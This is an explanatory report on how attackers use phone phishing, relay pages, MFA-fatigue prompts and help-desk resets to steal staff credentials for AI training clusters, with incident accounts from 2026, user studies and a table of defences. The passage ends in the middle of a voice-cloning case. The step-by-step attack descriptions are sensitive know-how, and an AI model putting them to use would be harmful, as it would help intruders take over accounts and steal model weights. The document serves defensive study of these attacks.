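# Social engineering and credential theft against AI training clusters: how the attacks work and which defences hold

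## How staff sign in to a training cluster, and what a thief could take

A training cluster is a group of linked computers, often thousands of them, that an organisation uses to train AI models. It holds the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and the code and data used to produce them, and it provides a great deal of computing power. Most of its users work elsewhere and log in over a network from a laptop. Social engineering means deceiving people into giving up access, and credential theft means stealing the passwords, codes, keys or tokens that computers use to identify a user. Either one lets an attacker log in as a member of staff without breaking any software.

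AI companies publish little about how their own staff sign in, so the path below combines two public sources. The first is the user documentation for Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer in Bristol, whose operators publish the login details because outside researchers need them. The machine has 5,448 GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic of training), according to McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods in *Isambard-AI*. The second source is OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), a short description of the company's research supercomputers. Probably no real researcher follows exactly this path, but the two systems have the same main parts.

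### From laptop to running job

A researcher first signs in through an identity provider, the service that checks who a person is and confirms it to the organisation's other systems. OpenAI used Microsoft's Entra ID in 2024. Isambard-AI's users first log in to a web portal, and university staff can use their home institution's login, according to *Setup*, a guide from BriCS, the Bristol centre that runs the machine. Companies commonly add single sign-on, so one login at the identity provider opens email, chat, documents, code and the cluster.

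The credential at this step is a password, which has no built-in expiry date. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the 2025 guideline from the US standards agency NIST, forbids services to make users change passwords periodically and requires a change only when there is evidence of compromise. NIST's rules bind federal agencies, and many companies use them as a reference. A stolen password can therefore remain valid for years. It should not give access on its own, because the identity provider also asks for a second proof of identity, which makes the sign-in multi-factor authentication (MFA).

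That second proof is often a one-time code. The University of Cambridge's *MultiFactor Authentication (MFA)* page describes a research cluster where users enter a six-digit number from an app, replaced every 30 seconds, in addition to their passwords and SSH keys. NIST allows codes sent by text message or phone call to remain valid for up to ten minutes. To get a session, a thief needs the password as well as the code and must enter both before the code expires, so an attacker who wants codes has to work while the victim is still on the phone or the web page.

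Once the check succeeds, the identity provider issues a session token, the data that keeps the user signed in. Anyone who copies the token may be able to act as the user without a password or second factor. Policy determines how long the token lasts. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, which defines three levels of authentication strength, recommends that sessions at the middle level end after 24 hours, or after one hour of inactivity. At the top level, it requires sessions to end after 12 hours and recommends ending them after 15 minutes of inactivity.

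Those limits work less neatly in practice because the identity provider and each application keep separate sessions. According to NIST's *Session Management*, ending one session leaves the others running, and an application whose session has expired can get a new one from the identity provider's live session without the user signing in again. So a stolen session at the identity provider is much more useful to a thief than a stolen session at one application.

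Applications also hold access tokens, which let them fetch things on the user's behalf and can stay valid long after the user has left. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a NIST draft (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), recommends that access tokens last no more than one hour, because they are hard to revoke. In many systems each application checks a token's signature itself and consults no central list, so cutting off every access token of a compromised user is, in the draft's words, "extremely complicated if not technically impossible". When an access token expires, the application uses a separate refresh token, which can last longer, to get the next one. A short life therefore limits the damage where revocation fails only if the thief did not get the refresh token too.

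The researcher then reaches the cluster through a gateway, a machine or service between the internet and the computers inside. BriCS lists a gateway host for Isambard-AI separately from the machine behind it, and OpenAI uses a VPN, an encrypted private connection. Isambard-AI uses an SSH certificate as the credential for this step. SSH is the standard way to get a command line on a remote machine. Its older credential is the plain SSH key, a file on the laptop that works until an administrator removes its counterpart from the cluster. Someone who copies a plain key may well still be using it months later, unless the file has a passphrase or the cluster also requires a code.

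A certificate limits how long an SSH key can be used to sign in. On Isambard-AI, the user presents a key through a login tool called Clifton, authenticates the account, and gets back a signed certificate for the services he or she may use, according to StackHPC, a computing firm. BriCS says the certificates last 12 hours, after which the user has to authenticate again. A thief with the key and a fresh certificate gets a command line with the researcher's rights for about 12 hours. The access may last a little longer, because BriCS closes an idle command line only after 24 hours, so an open session can apparently outlast the certificate.

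OpenAI manages its research work with Kubernetes, software that starts programs across many machines and keeps them running. A researcher's role determines which parts of the cluster they can access. The company does not say how long the credential for this access lasts.

The researcher next submits a job, and the job scheduler queues it and assigns it GPUs. This normally requires no further login, because the scheduler accepts jobs from anyone who got past the gateway. The job can keep running under that person's name for days after every token and certificate behind it has expired. A thief who steals the login at this stage gets computing time and can read or change whatever the account can. How much the thief gets depends on a record kept separately from the login. According to MyAccessID's documentation, one system at Isambard-AI establishes who the user is and another holds the list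 of projects and members, so a valid login that belongs to no project should give no access.

During training, the job saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, to storage. OpenAI requires more than one person to approve access to storage that holds sensitive weights. The permission expires after a set time, which the company does not publish, unless someone renews it. A thief who takes over the account of a researcher with current permission gets the same access, but from any other account the thief has to request access and get it approved. This makes storage access the one step on the path where a complete set of stolen credentials may still not be enough.

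### The kinds of second factor

The table runs from weakest to strongest. The two ends follow NIST's rules. The order in the middle is less certain, and one could argue for swapping app codes and number matching.

| Second factor | What a successful sign-in proves | NIST's position |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt: a phone notification with "approve" and "deny" | Someone with the enrolled phone pressed "approve" | No longer acceptable |
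| One-time code by text or call | The person signing in knows a code that went to that phone number | Acceptable with restrictions; does not resist phishing |
| One-time code from an app | The person signing in knows a code that the enrolled device made moments ago | Acceptable; does not resist phishing |
| Number matching: a prompt that makes the user type a number from the sign-in screen | The person with the phone saw that number, or heard it from someone who did | Acceptable; does not resist phishing |
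| Passkey that syncs between devices | A device with a copy of the key answered the genuine site | Resists phishing; not acceptable at the top level |
| Security key: a hardware token whose key cannot leave it | That piece of hardware was there and answered the genuine site | Resists phishing; acceptable at the top level with a PIN, password or fingerprint |

NIST ranks approval prompts below text messages because attackers send prompt after prompt until a tired user approves one to make them stop. Its rules now require the user to transfer a secret from one device to the other. Choosing from a short list of numbers does not count, since the user might guess right.

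Guessing by outsiders is a much smaller worry. NIST caps consecutive failed attempts at 100, which gives an attacker about a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code. Codes are vulnerable mainly because a person can read one out over the phone or type it into the wrong page. In a relay attack, a fake sign-in page passes everything the victim types to the real one and captures the resulting session. Security keys and passkeys provide phishing-resistant sign-in because they hold a cryptographic key that works only with the genuine site, and the user has no code to give away. OpenAI gives its staff YubiKeys, a brand of security key, according to the trade publication IT Brief New Zealand.

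This ranking covers only second factors already on the account. Attackers can bypass them through enrolment (adding a new factor) or recovery (restoring access after someone loses one). If a help desk agrees to enrol an attacker's phone or security key, the attacker has a genuine factor of whatever strength he chooses. Perhaps for this reason, NIST treats even a change of phone number as the enrolment of a new factor. It also bans the use of voice recognition to check identity.

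### Credentials that belong to machines

Much of the traffic inside a cluster comes from programs that fetch data, start jobs and copy checkpoints without a person involved, and these programs need credentials too. An API key is a long secret string that a program presents to a service, and it typically works until someone deletes it. A service account is an account that belongs to a program. Programs can't use a phone or touch a security key, so there is no second factor, and the service usually checks only that the program has the secret.

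These secrets are usually kept in configuration files, in storage for passwords and keys, and in the automated pipelines that build and update the cluster's software. A thief who has stolen a staff member's login can therefore use it to get machine credentials, which are attractive because an API key may still work after the staff member's session ends. OpenAI restricts who can create, open or trigger its infrastructure pipelines because the pipelines have access to secrets.

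The usual remedy is to give programs credentials that expire. OpenAI's customer guide *Configuring workload identity federation for Microsoft Azure* describes how a program running in Microsoft's cloud can exchange its existing cloud token for a short-lived OpenAI token, with no stored API key. Microsoft recommends a similar arrangement for programs on its Kubernetes service. Galluzzo and Regenscheid add that refresh tokens held by programs need further protection, such as registering the device they come from and watching for signs of theft.

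Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on someone's behalf, fit neither category well. OpenAI's guide covers its own agent, Codex, as one more program with a token. But an agent on a researcher's laptop may also work with the researcher's own logins, for hours at a stretch, and the cluster's records may then show only the researcher's name. A thief who controls that laptop gets everything the agent can reach. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reports that it monitors its internal coding agents and has cut back standing privileges, meaning rights that an account holds all the time whether it needs them or not. Specialists seem to regard the problem as open. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 people from industry, government and research what AI security most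 needs, and rules for what agents may do came third in importance. (Some of the paper's writers work for firms that sell related services, as they disclose.)

### What is worth stealing

OpenAI puts unreleased model weights first among the things its research systems protect. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on defending AI data centres against states, gives two reasons for protecting weights. A thief gets very expensive work for nothing, and can remove the developer's safety training. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. A thief who gets into such a laptop can take the weights without going through most of the sign-in path described above.

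Research code and methods are much smaller than model weights, and Thiergart considers them harder to protect, since a valuable idea can be "just a couple lines of code". A thief could capture those lines in a screenshot, while copying out the weights of a large model takes time and shows up in network traffic.

The most obvious loss is computing time, since a thief can run his own jobs on hardware that somebody else pays for. Damage to a training run could be worse. Someone who can alter the training data, the code or a checkpoint can make the model perform badly or behave in ways its developer did not intend, without taking any data out of the cluster. Thiergart warns that even covert sabotage, which is very hard to detect and may take effect gradually at first, could set a developer back substantially. She argues that the incentive for sabotage grows as rivals catch up, because a competitor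 with an equally good model gains little from stealing the developer's model but a lot from delaying its work. This is a forecast about motives, and she gives no example of it happening.

A login that opens only chat and documents may still give a thief part of what is on this list. Design notes, experiment write-ups and arguments between colleagues describe the company's methods, so a thief who reads them can take a good part of the checkpoints' value even if the checkpoints themselves are well guarded. Staff sometimes paste passwords and API keys into messages. Conversations also show who approves access to the weights, who is on holiday, and how people at the company ask the help desk for things, which makes the thief's next phone call more convincing.

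### Ways in, and how much anyone knows about them

Attackers get such logins by four main routes. They deceive the user or the help desk into giving or resetting access, often by telephone (phone phishing, or vishing). They wear down the person who answers the approval prompts. They have the victim's phone number moved to a SIM card they control (a SIM swap) so that they receive the codes. Or they recruit an insider, an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access.

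It is hard to say how often any of this happens at AI companies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) find in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders can see little of how the leading developers safeguard their systems, though they accept that many of the details are confidential for good reason. OpenAI, for instance, withholds how it detects intruders in its research environment. The details that companies do publish also go out of date. The 2024 post describes a system on Microsoft's cloud alone, while an undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, mentions several clouds. RAND, a research institute, has a scale of security levels for AI developers, ranging from defences against amateurs to defences against the most capable states. According to Thiergart, no public statement places the companies on this scale.

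Most of the detailed evidence therefore comes from attacks on other kinds of organisation, such as software firms, casinos, phone companies and university computing centres. It applies fairly well to the early steps of the path, because help desks and identity providers work much the same way everywhere. It applies much less well to the last step, since few other businesses keep so much of their value in a handful of files. Companies could narrow this gap in the evidence by telling each other about attacks, and the people Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better incident sharing second in importance among their priorities.

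## Incident reports: phone calls to employees and help desks

Attackers either call an employee, pose as IT support and lead the employee to a fake sign-in page, or call the help desk, pose as an employee and ask for a new password or second factor. Both methods let the attacker sign in as a real employee. The public record for 2026 has much more on calls to employees than on calls to help desks, probably because several security companies spent the year tracking the same few extortion campaigns.

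### The relay attack, step by step

The most detailed account is *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026), from Google's threat intelligence group. It describes a gang that Google has not identified and tracks as UNC6671.

Before calling, the gang puts up a copy of the target company's sign-in page at a web address that contains the company's name. It hires people to make the calls, and they often ring an employee's personal mobile, which keeps the conversation away from the company's security tools and normal support channels. The caller claims to be from IT and says the employee must move to a passkey or update a second factor. This story also makes any genuine security alert that follows look like part of the update.

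The rest happens fast:

1. The employee opens the fake page and types in a username and password.
2. The attacker immediately enters both at the company's real identity provider.
3. The real provider asks for a second factor, so a code or an approval prompt arrives on the employee's phone. The employee thinks this is part of the set-up and passes on the code or presses "approve".
4. The provider accepts the sign-in and gives the attacker a session.
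5. The attacker opens the account's security settings and enrols a device of his own as a second factor.

The last step largely determines how long the attacker can stay, because a stolen session expires but an enrolled device works until someone notices and removes it.

Number matching doesn't help much against a caller, because the provider shows the number to whoever is signing in. Here that is the attacker, who tells the employee what to type. Okta, a large identity provider, warned about this in January, according to Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters flip the script on MFA in new data theft attacks* (2026).

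Some gangs do the relaying by hand. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) describes a phishing kit that an extortion group called Pink aimed at Microsoft's identity provider, which OpenAI used in 2024. A person at a control panel chooses which page the victim sees next, and the victim's browser checks for new instructions every second. A loading screen follows the password page. Bordjiba, who works for Okta, assumes that the operator uses this pause to try the password at Microsoft and see which second factor is required, so that the next fake page can request the same one.

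The kit then shows the victim a fake passkey registration, with instructions to save a "recovery key" made of random words and confirm the last word. Real passkey registration involves neither step. Bordjiba thinks this keeps the victim busy while the attacker enrols his own passkey, a phishing-resistant credential, in the real account. Microsoft would then send the victim a genuine notice that the account has a new passkey, which the victim would take as confirmation. Okta reconstructed the fake pages from the kit's code and had not seen a Microsoft account taken over, so the attacker's enrolment and the victim's reaction to the notice are well-founded guesses.

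Once inside, the gangs steal documents. Larsen and colleagues describe one case in which UNC6671 used a script to steal more than a million files from a company's SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's services for storing documents. In some intrusions, the logs recorded the files the script fetched as "accessed" rather than "downloaded", and many monitoring teams treat "accessed" as harmless. Help Net Security reports that another group searched its victims' documents for words such as "confidential", "internal" and "vpn". At an AI company, a thief could learn from a document about the VPN how to approach the cluster, but none of these accounts describes an attacker doing so. These gangs make money by threatening to publish stolen files, and ordinary business files are enough for that.

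### The campaigns of 2026

In January callers told employees at various companies that their second-factor settings needed updating. Extortion demands followed under the name ShinyHunters, an established data-theft gang. Silent Push, a security firm, listed about 100 organisations as targets. There was no evidence that the attackers had broken into any of them when TechRadar's *Massive identity theft campaign targeting Okta single sign-on* covered the list.

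Computer Weekly's *Wave of ShinyHunters vishing attacks spreading fast* reports what three companies have confirmed. Crunchbase, a business data provider, confirmed that hackers had stolen files and leaked a 402-megabyte archive after failing to extort money from it. Betterment, an investment firm, was the only one of the three to report social engineering. It said an intruder had got into some of its systems this way and had sent customers a fraudulent cryptocurrency message. SoundCloud disclosed a breach from December 2025, but its notice didn't mention phone calls or deception. Stronger evidence for the method comes from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, which described the calls, the fake pages and the newly enrolled devices. Mandiant also concluded that at least two separate groups were involved and tied only one of them to ShinyHunters.

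The other, UNC6671, had targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and Britain under the brand BlackFile by May, according to Larsen and colleagues. It then announced that BlackFile was closing "under this name". In August, according to SecurityWeek's *Vishing Extortion Group UNC6671 Rebrands After Making Millions*, Google reported that the gang was still active as Redact, Pink, Helix and Falcon and had shifted towards financial and professional services firms. It had also improved its methods. In some recent cases the caller faked the company's real help-desk number so that it appeared on the victim's phone. The attackers also used stolen mailboxes to reset passwords for applications outside single sign-on, and deleted the messages that would have given them away.

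The figure most often quoted for the summer, more than 200 companies in about five weeks, counts companies for which the attackers had built a fake site (Biometric Update, *Wall Street vishing attacks expose voice as a weak link*). Reuters found many of the names, including Blackstone, KKR and Bridgewater, by examining web addresses linked to infrastructure that Google had identified. A fake site shows that the gang planned an attack, but not that anyone called the company or that anyone there was deceived. Of the hedge funds targeted, Point72 told investors that the attackers had taken no customer information, and Two Sigma said it had no indication of any effect on its data or systems. Citadel declined to say whether the attackers had got in.

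The breach at Apollo Global Management is the clearest confirmed case. According to Mondaq, the investment firm disclosed in a letter filed with California's attorney general on 21 August that attackers had used social engineering to enter its cloud systems between 6 and 10 July and had taken names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. SecurityWeek reports that Google traced more than $10 million in Bitcoin to 18 of the gang's wallets between January and May, which is also fairly solid evidence that the method works. Paganini (2026) points out in *Hackers Impersonate IT Support to Breach Leading Financial Companies* that the firms that paid have stayed anonymous.

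Gartner, a research and advisory firm, called the summer attacks AI-powered voice phishing, and other reports said the attackers used, or could use, artificial voices. Biometric Update notes that Google's reports contain no confirmation by investigators of a cloned or AI-generated voice in any call. The gang may not have needed one, because most employees of a large company don't know what the person at the IT help desk sounds like.

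In the November campaign, Okta used domain records alone to link a new leak site, Inception, to O-UNC-053, a group it had been following since March. For months the group's targets had turned up on the ShinyHunters leak site, where extortionists publish stolen files, between one and 28 days after the group registered fake sign-in addresses for them. Police arrested two alleged ShinyHunters associates in September and the leak site went offline. Inception appeared on 16 November, listing companies for which O-UNC-053 had registered addresses six to 19 days earlier. Okta concluded that the group had very likely changed brands but could not tell whether the group runs Inception or works with whoever does, according to Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters-linked crew resurfaces on new leak site* (2026).

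Infobae's *Un grupo de extorsión llama por teléfono a empleados* (2026) reports that Inception denies being ShinyHunters and says the overlap comes from using the same commercial web services. The group claims seven victims, including the chip maker AMD, PepsiCo and the health insurer Cigna. None had publicly confirmed an intrusion by late November, and Okta could not establish whether the published files were authentic. The attackers prepared for these companies in particular before naming them, which makes an attempted attack likely but is much weaker evidence that one succeeded.

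The callers in this campaign used a new pretext, sending employees to what looked like a legal or compliance site. They had checked beforehand how each company's staff sign in. Most of the fake pages imitated Okta, but the one for the carmaker Lucid Motors copied a different provider's login. ReversingLabs, another security firm, confirmed the phishing kit on 21 web addresses and attributed 41 more to the operation with high confidence, according to Infosecurity Magazine. None of the legal-themed addresses was set up for email, so companies' email filters had no messages from them to detect.

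TecnoAndroid's *Inception, la gang del vishing che punta alle credenziali SSO* lists one AI developer, Anthropic, among the brands that the campaign's addresses imitated, but adds that such an address doesn't prove the company was a target. This is a single secondary source, and at most it suggests that someone running such attacks thought it worth preparing to target an AI company.

Nobody is sure how many gangs there are. Google puts Pink under UNC6671. Okta tracks Pink as O-UNC-066, while GuidePoint Security's *Bird Watching* matches UNC6671 to a different Okta label, O-UNC-045. The security firm Arctic Wolf thinks the brand names may be affiliates or rebrands, according to Help Net Security's *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access*. Google also says separate groups might be renting the same phishing service. The number of gangs makes little practical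 difference to defenders, since the calls and fake pages work in much the same way. But adding up the companies' counts would probably count some victims twice.

### Calls to the help desk

The second kind of attack is technically simpler because it needs no fake site. The attacker calls the help desk, gives an employee's name and says he can't sign in. If the help desk believes him, it resets the password, removes the old second factor and enrols a new one. The attacker then signs in at the genuine page with valid credentials, and the employee may notice nothing until a login stops working.

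*Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* (Diallo, 2025) describes a group that Okta has tracked since August 2025. Its members deceive help-desk staff, take over employees' accounts and alter data in payroll systems. The targets include schools, manufacturers, retailers and healthcare companies. The ShinyHunters callers seem to target both employees and help desks. According to National Law Review, they either direct staff to a fake sign-in page or pose as an employee and ask the help desk to change that employee's credentials.

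Help desks are exposed because their job includes helping people who have lost their normal proof of identity. Agents need another way to check who is calling, and traditionally they ask questions. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) tells help desks to reject any request that rests only on an employee number, a Social Security number or a manager's name, because the ShinyHunters groups already have such details from earlier breaches. National Law Review gives nearly the opposite advice, and suggests checking callers against internal information that only employees would have.

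Mandiant's argument is the stronger one. Larsen and colleagues reproduce a typical UNC6671 ransom note, in which the gang claims to have stolen a company's whole staff directory, with mobile numbers, job titles and reporting lines. Extortionists have reason to exaggerate, but the gang certainly did take large numbers of internal files. After one such theft, a caller could answer most of the questions a help desk is likely to ask.

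Mandiant has also seen callers pose as support staff from an outside vendor to get access. It tells help desk agents to end such a call and contact the vendor's account manager using details already on file.

The help desk an attacker calls to get into a training cluster may belong to another organisation. Isambard-AI, for example, accepts logins from researchers' home universities, and its operators can't control how carefully each university's help desk checks callers.

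### Which step each defence interrupts

| Defence | Step it interrupts | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The employee hangs up and calls a known support number | The call, before the fake page opens | The employee is in a hurry or believes the number on the screen |
| The help desk calls back on the number already on file | The reset request | The attacker controls that number, or has had it changed |
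| Live video with a government ID, or a visit in person | The reset request | The agent makes an exception |
| The employee's manager confirms through another channel | The reset request | The attacker controls the manager's chat or email, or the manager approves without checking |
| Limits, delays and alerts on new enrolments | The attacker's enrolment of his own device | The attacker deletes the alert, or the victim expects it |
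| Sign-in from managed devices only | The attacker's sign-in with stolen credentials | The attacker takes over a company laptop |

Most of these measures, though not the delay, come from Mandiant's guidance. That guidance deserves some weight because it draws on the experience of people who respond to such break-ins, but Mandiant gives no figures for how often any measure has stopped an attack. The last column is mostly inference from how the attacks work.

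Calling an employee back on the number on file takes little effort and defeats a faked caller number, because the new call goes to the number's real owner. But the number on file has to be right, because an attacker who first persuades the help desk to "update" it will receive the call. NIST's rule on changes of phone number helps prevent this by requiring the same checks as for a new security key.

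In the more demanding video check, the employee holds an official ID next to their face, and the agent compares the two and checks the name against company records. If video isn't possible, the employee may have to come in person. Mandiant proposes this as a temporary measure for periods of heightened risk, presumably because few companies would accept it for every lost phone. An AI company could reasonably make it permanent for the few people who can access model weights. The manager's approval is also required, and it should not be given by chat or email alone. UNC6671 has been sending ransom notes from hijacked company email and Microsoft Teams accounts since March, so an attacker could also send a false approval from a manager's account.

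Okta recommends alerting users to every change to their second factors, but the 2026 cases show that attackers can keep users from seeing these alerts. In one January intrusion they deleted Okta's email about the new security method. By August UNC6671 was doing this systematically, and its operators even removed company-wide security alerts from the mailboxes they controlled, according to PYMNTS's *Hackers Spoof IT Helpdesk Numbers to Steal Enterprise Cloud Data*. A victim who does see the alert may be expecting it after a phone call about "setting up a passkey". The alert is more useful if a copy goes to the security team. Larsen and colleagues suggest that such teams look for a new factor enrolled right after a series of failed or abandoned sign-in challenges.

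Restricting enrolment seems more promising. Okta lets administrators set rules on who may add a second factor, depending on the network, the device and the factors the user already has. With a strict enough rule, an attacker who has relayed a single code gets a session but can't turn it into lasting access. Mandiant advises companies under attack to switch off new enrolments for a while. A permanent waiting period for new enrolments would be a milder measure. Larsen and colleagues stress that the gang enrols its device before the victim or the security team can react, so even a delay of a few hours would take away that advantage. However, an employee with a new phone might lose half a day's work.

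The rule on managed devices applies earlier, at sign-in. The identity provider checks whether the company owns and maintains the computer, and refuses the sign-in if not, even when the password and code are correct. There is a little direct evidence that this would have mattered. Larsen and colleagues publish two log records of UNC6671 taking files, one from February and one from March, and both mark the device as unmanaged. In the February record, the attacker's script had also identified itself as Microsoft Office to get past basic filters. That would have got it past a rule based on the program's stated identity, but a device check should have stopped it.

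According to Mondaq, Google, the FBI and CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) all recommend phishing-resistant sign-in against these campaigns. That should break the relay when the attacker needs a second factor, but a company that buys security keys for everyone still needs the checks on resets.

### Who is missing from the record

Case reports mostly describe attacks that worked. When an employee gets suspicious and hangs up, the call leaves little trace, especially if it came to a personal phone. Bridewell, a British security firm, describes one of the few documented failed attacks, in which security controls blocked a fake page before anyone had entered a password. Unsuccessful calls probably outnumber successful ones, but nobody has published a count.

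Fake web addresses are the nearest substitute, but counting them can overstate or understate the number of attacks. Cheek (2026), in *Finding and Notifying a ShinyHunters Claims Impersonation Campaign Before It Activated*, found 61 addresses that imitated 48 organisations, and the attackers had not used any of the addresses. Counting those as attacks would have added 48 targets that nobody is known to have called. However, Larsen and colleagues report that UNC6671 often uses an address within minutes of registering it, and one address can be used for calls to any number of employees.

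Successful attacks can stay hidden too. Extortionists have little reason to name a company that pays. State notification laws make some other attacks public, but according to Mondaq they apply only when someone acquires personal information. Apollo lost Social Security numbers and had to notify California's attorney general. An AI company that lost only research code or a checkpoint would have no such duty under those laws, so these thefts may be less likely to become public than the theft of a customer list.

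The companies that publish the reports also sell protection, so they have a reason to stress the threat and the remedies they offer. Okta, for example, sells the phishing-resistant sign-in it recommends. But its technical findings are specific enough for other firms to check, and Google and ReversingLabs describe much the same attack. The number of calls the gangs made is also unknown, so no one can say whether a typical company's staff give way to one caller in five or one in five hundred.

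## Experiments with staff: approval prompts, phishing training and simulated calls

Unlike incident reports, experiments can show how often staff give in to an attacker, because researchers know how many people received the fake email or unexpected prompt. Large workplace trials have mostly used email, though criminals now seem to do better by phone. Hurley reports in the trade publication IT Brew that Mandiant attributed 11% of intrusions in 2025 to phone phishing and 6% to email phishing.

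### Repeated approval prompts

An attacker who has an employee's password can enter it repeatedly at the real sign-in page, sending an approval prompt each time, until the employee approves one by accident or to stop the prompts. Security staff call this MFA fatigue. The attacker often also calls or messages the employee, posing as IT, to give them a reason to approve.

The best-known victim is Uber. According to its *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought a contractor's work password on the dark web, after malware infected the contractor's personal device. He tried to log in repeatedly until the contractor accepted one of the approval prompts. The attacker then got into several other employees' accounts, which gave him elevated rights in tools such as Slack, the company's chat system. He downloaded some Slack messages and invoice data, and announced himself in a company-wide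 chat channel. Uber found no changes to its code and no sign that he had reached the systems behind its app. It linked him to Lapsus$, a gang that had attacked several technology companies that year.

*Understanding MFA Fatigue Attacks*, a blog post by the security firm Secure Ideas, adds that the attacker messaged the contractor on WhatsApp, posing as IT support, and said the requests were legitimate. Uber's own account doesn't mention this. If the attacker did send that message, annoyance explains less of the breach than the term "fatigue" implies.

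At Cisco, a maker of network equipment, the attacker used both methods. Cisco Talos (2022), the company's threat research group, reports that he first took over an employee's personal Google account, where the employee's browser had saved passwords, including the one for Cisco. Over several days, callers with various accents claimed to work for support organisations the employee trusted and asked the employee to accept the approval prompts. After the employee accepted one, the attacker enrolled several of his own devices as second factors, logged in to the VPN, gained administrator rights and copied employees' authentication data from the company's central directory.

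Cisco removed the attacker and made the whole company change passwords. He tried to get back in for weeks, mostly by targeting employees he guessed had changed only one character of their old password. Cisco says it identified no effect on its business, and Talos found no evidence that he had reached product development or code signing. Both are the company's own judgements, but it was unusually frank about how far he got.

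In both cases the password leaked from somewhere the employer's security team couldn't see, a contractor's own device in one and an employee's private browser account in the other. An AI company faces the same problem when a researcher lets a home browser save a work password. If that password leaks, only the second factor keeps the attacker out of the account.

### The arithmetic of fifty prompts

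Suppose an employee wrongly approves 1% of unexpected prompts. The chance of refusing fifty in a row is 0.99^50, or about 0.605, so an attacker who sends fifty prompts has about a 39% chance of getting at least one approval. That chance would be just under 10% with ten prompts and 63% with a hundred.

This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, each with the same 1% chance. That is almost certainly wrong for fifty prompts to one person, and the true figure could be much lower or much higher.

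It could be lower because people differ. If the 1% average comes from one employee in a hundred approving every prompt and the rest approving none, fifty prompts to a randomly chosen employee still succeed only 1% of the time. There is some evidence of lasting differences like this in how people treat phishing emails. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a large research university. Staff who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, against 9% for everyone else, and most of that repeat clicking reflected stable differences between people. An employee may also get suspicious after the third prompt and call the security team, which makes the other 47 useless.

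The approval rate could be higher with repeated prompts because annoyance builds up, and someone who would reject the first prompt may approve the thirtieth. A call from someone posing as IT makes approval much more likely still. The employee then expects a prompt and thinks approving it is right, so a 1% error rate for unexpected prompts no longer applies.

Independence is a much better assumption when the attacker has fifty employees' passwords and sends each employee one prompt, because their decisions are largely unrelated, at least until somebody warns the rest. The chance that the attacker gets at least the one approval needed is then reasonably estimated at 39%.

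### Limits, locations and numbers

Companies have three common ways to make prompts safer. The simplest is to have the identity provider stop sending prompts after a few refusals or unanswered requests. With a limit of three, the attacker's chance of getting an approval in the calculation above falls from 39% to about 3%. But a limit per account doesn't stop an attacker who sends one prompt to each of fifty people, or a caller who needs only one prompt. It may also let anyone with an employee's password lock that employee out.

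A low limit probably wouldn't trouble honest users much. *DuoLungo* (2026) analysed sign-in records from 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine, who used prompts from Duo, a widely used provider of second factors. A prompt took nearly eight seconds on average, and 4.35% of sign-ins failed because the user didn't complete it. If these failures are independent, three in a row should happen about once in 12,000 attempts, though a phone with a flat battery will fail every time. A single failed prompt is too common to be a useful alarm.

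The second method is to show the location of the computer that is trying to sign in. Jubur, Shrestha and colleagues (2021), in *Bypassing Push-based Second Factor and Passwordless Authentication with Human-Indistinguishable Notifications*, tested how much this helps when a user is also signing in. Participants in a small laboratory study logged in to an imitation Gmail account. Just afterwards, a simulated attacker logged in to the same account, so a second prompt appeared on top of the first. When the second prompt showed the attacker's own details, the attack succeeded 68% of the time. When the details matched the participant's, including the city, the attack succeeded about 99% of the time.

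So a wrong location stopped roughly three attacks in ten, and an attacker in the same city as the victim could avoid showing one. The participants were mostly young, educated and used to technology, and the researchers expect ordinary users to do worse. They also calculate that at least one of three attempts would succeed about 97% of the time, but this figure depends on the same doubtful assumption of independence. Their results apply to an attacker who knows roughly when the victim is signing in. They expect most users to reject or ignore an unexpected prompt, so 68% would be far too high an estimate for the first prompts at Uber.

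The third method, number matching, is the best. An employee who isn't signing in has no number to type, so they can't approve the attacker's prompt by pressing buttons in irritation. If the attacker's prompt arrives alongside a genuine one, the number on the employee's sign-in screen won't work for the attacker's prompt.

A weaker version shows a code on both devices and asks the user to compare them before tapping "approve". In *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025) tested this on 65 people, who each went through 24 logins, some of them fraudulent. They approved 98.5% of the genuine logins on a PC and 95.8% of those on a phone. They also approved about 49.5% of the fraudulent ones, although the codes didn't match. Neither longer codes nor the type of device made a significant difference.

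Many participants evidently approved without comparing the codes properly. They could not have done that if they had to type the number, so the 49.5% error rate does not apply to that stricter form of number matching. The result does support NIST's rule, described earlier, that the user must transfer a secret between devices. It is hard to know which way the laboratory setting biased the result. The volunteers had no real account to lose, but they saw far more attacks in one session than an employee would see in years, which should have made them more alert.

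Laboratory sessions are less suited to studying the attack that Uber suffered, because fatigue takes time to build up. *User-to-PC Authentication Through Confirmation on Mobile Devices* (2025), in which 30 people confirmed sign-ins on phones and smartwatches, lists susceptibility to fatigue attacks among the things it did not assess.

### A cloned voice asks for a number

As Okta warned, callers can get round number matching by telling the employee which number to type. TechTarget's *Real-world AI voice cloning attack* describes a case in which this worked. A large business had hired the writer, ethical hacker Rob Shapland, to try to break into a senior leader's email account, a kind of authorised attack that companies call a red-team exercise.

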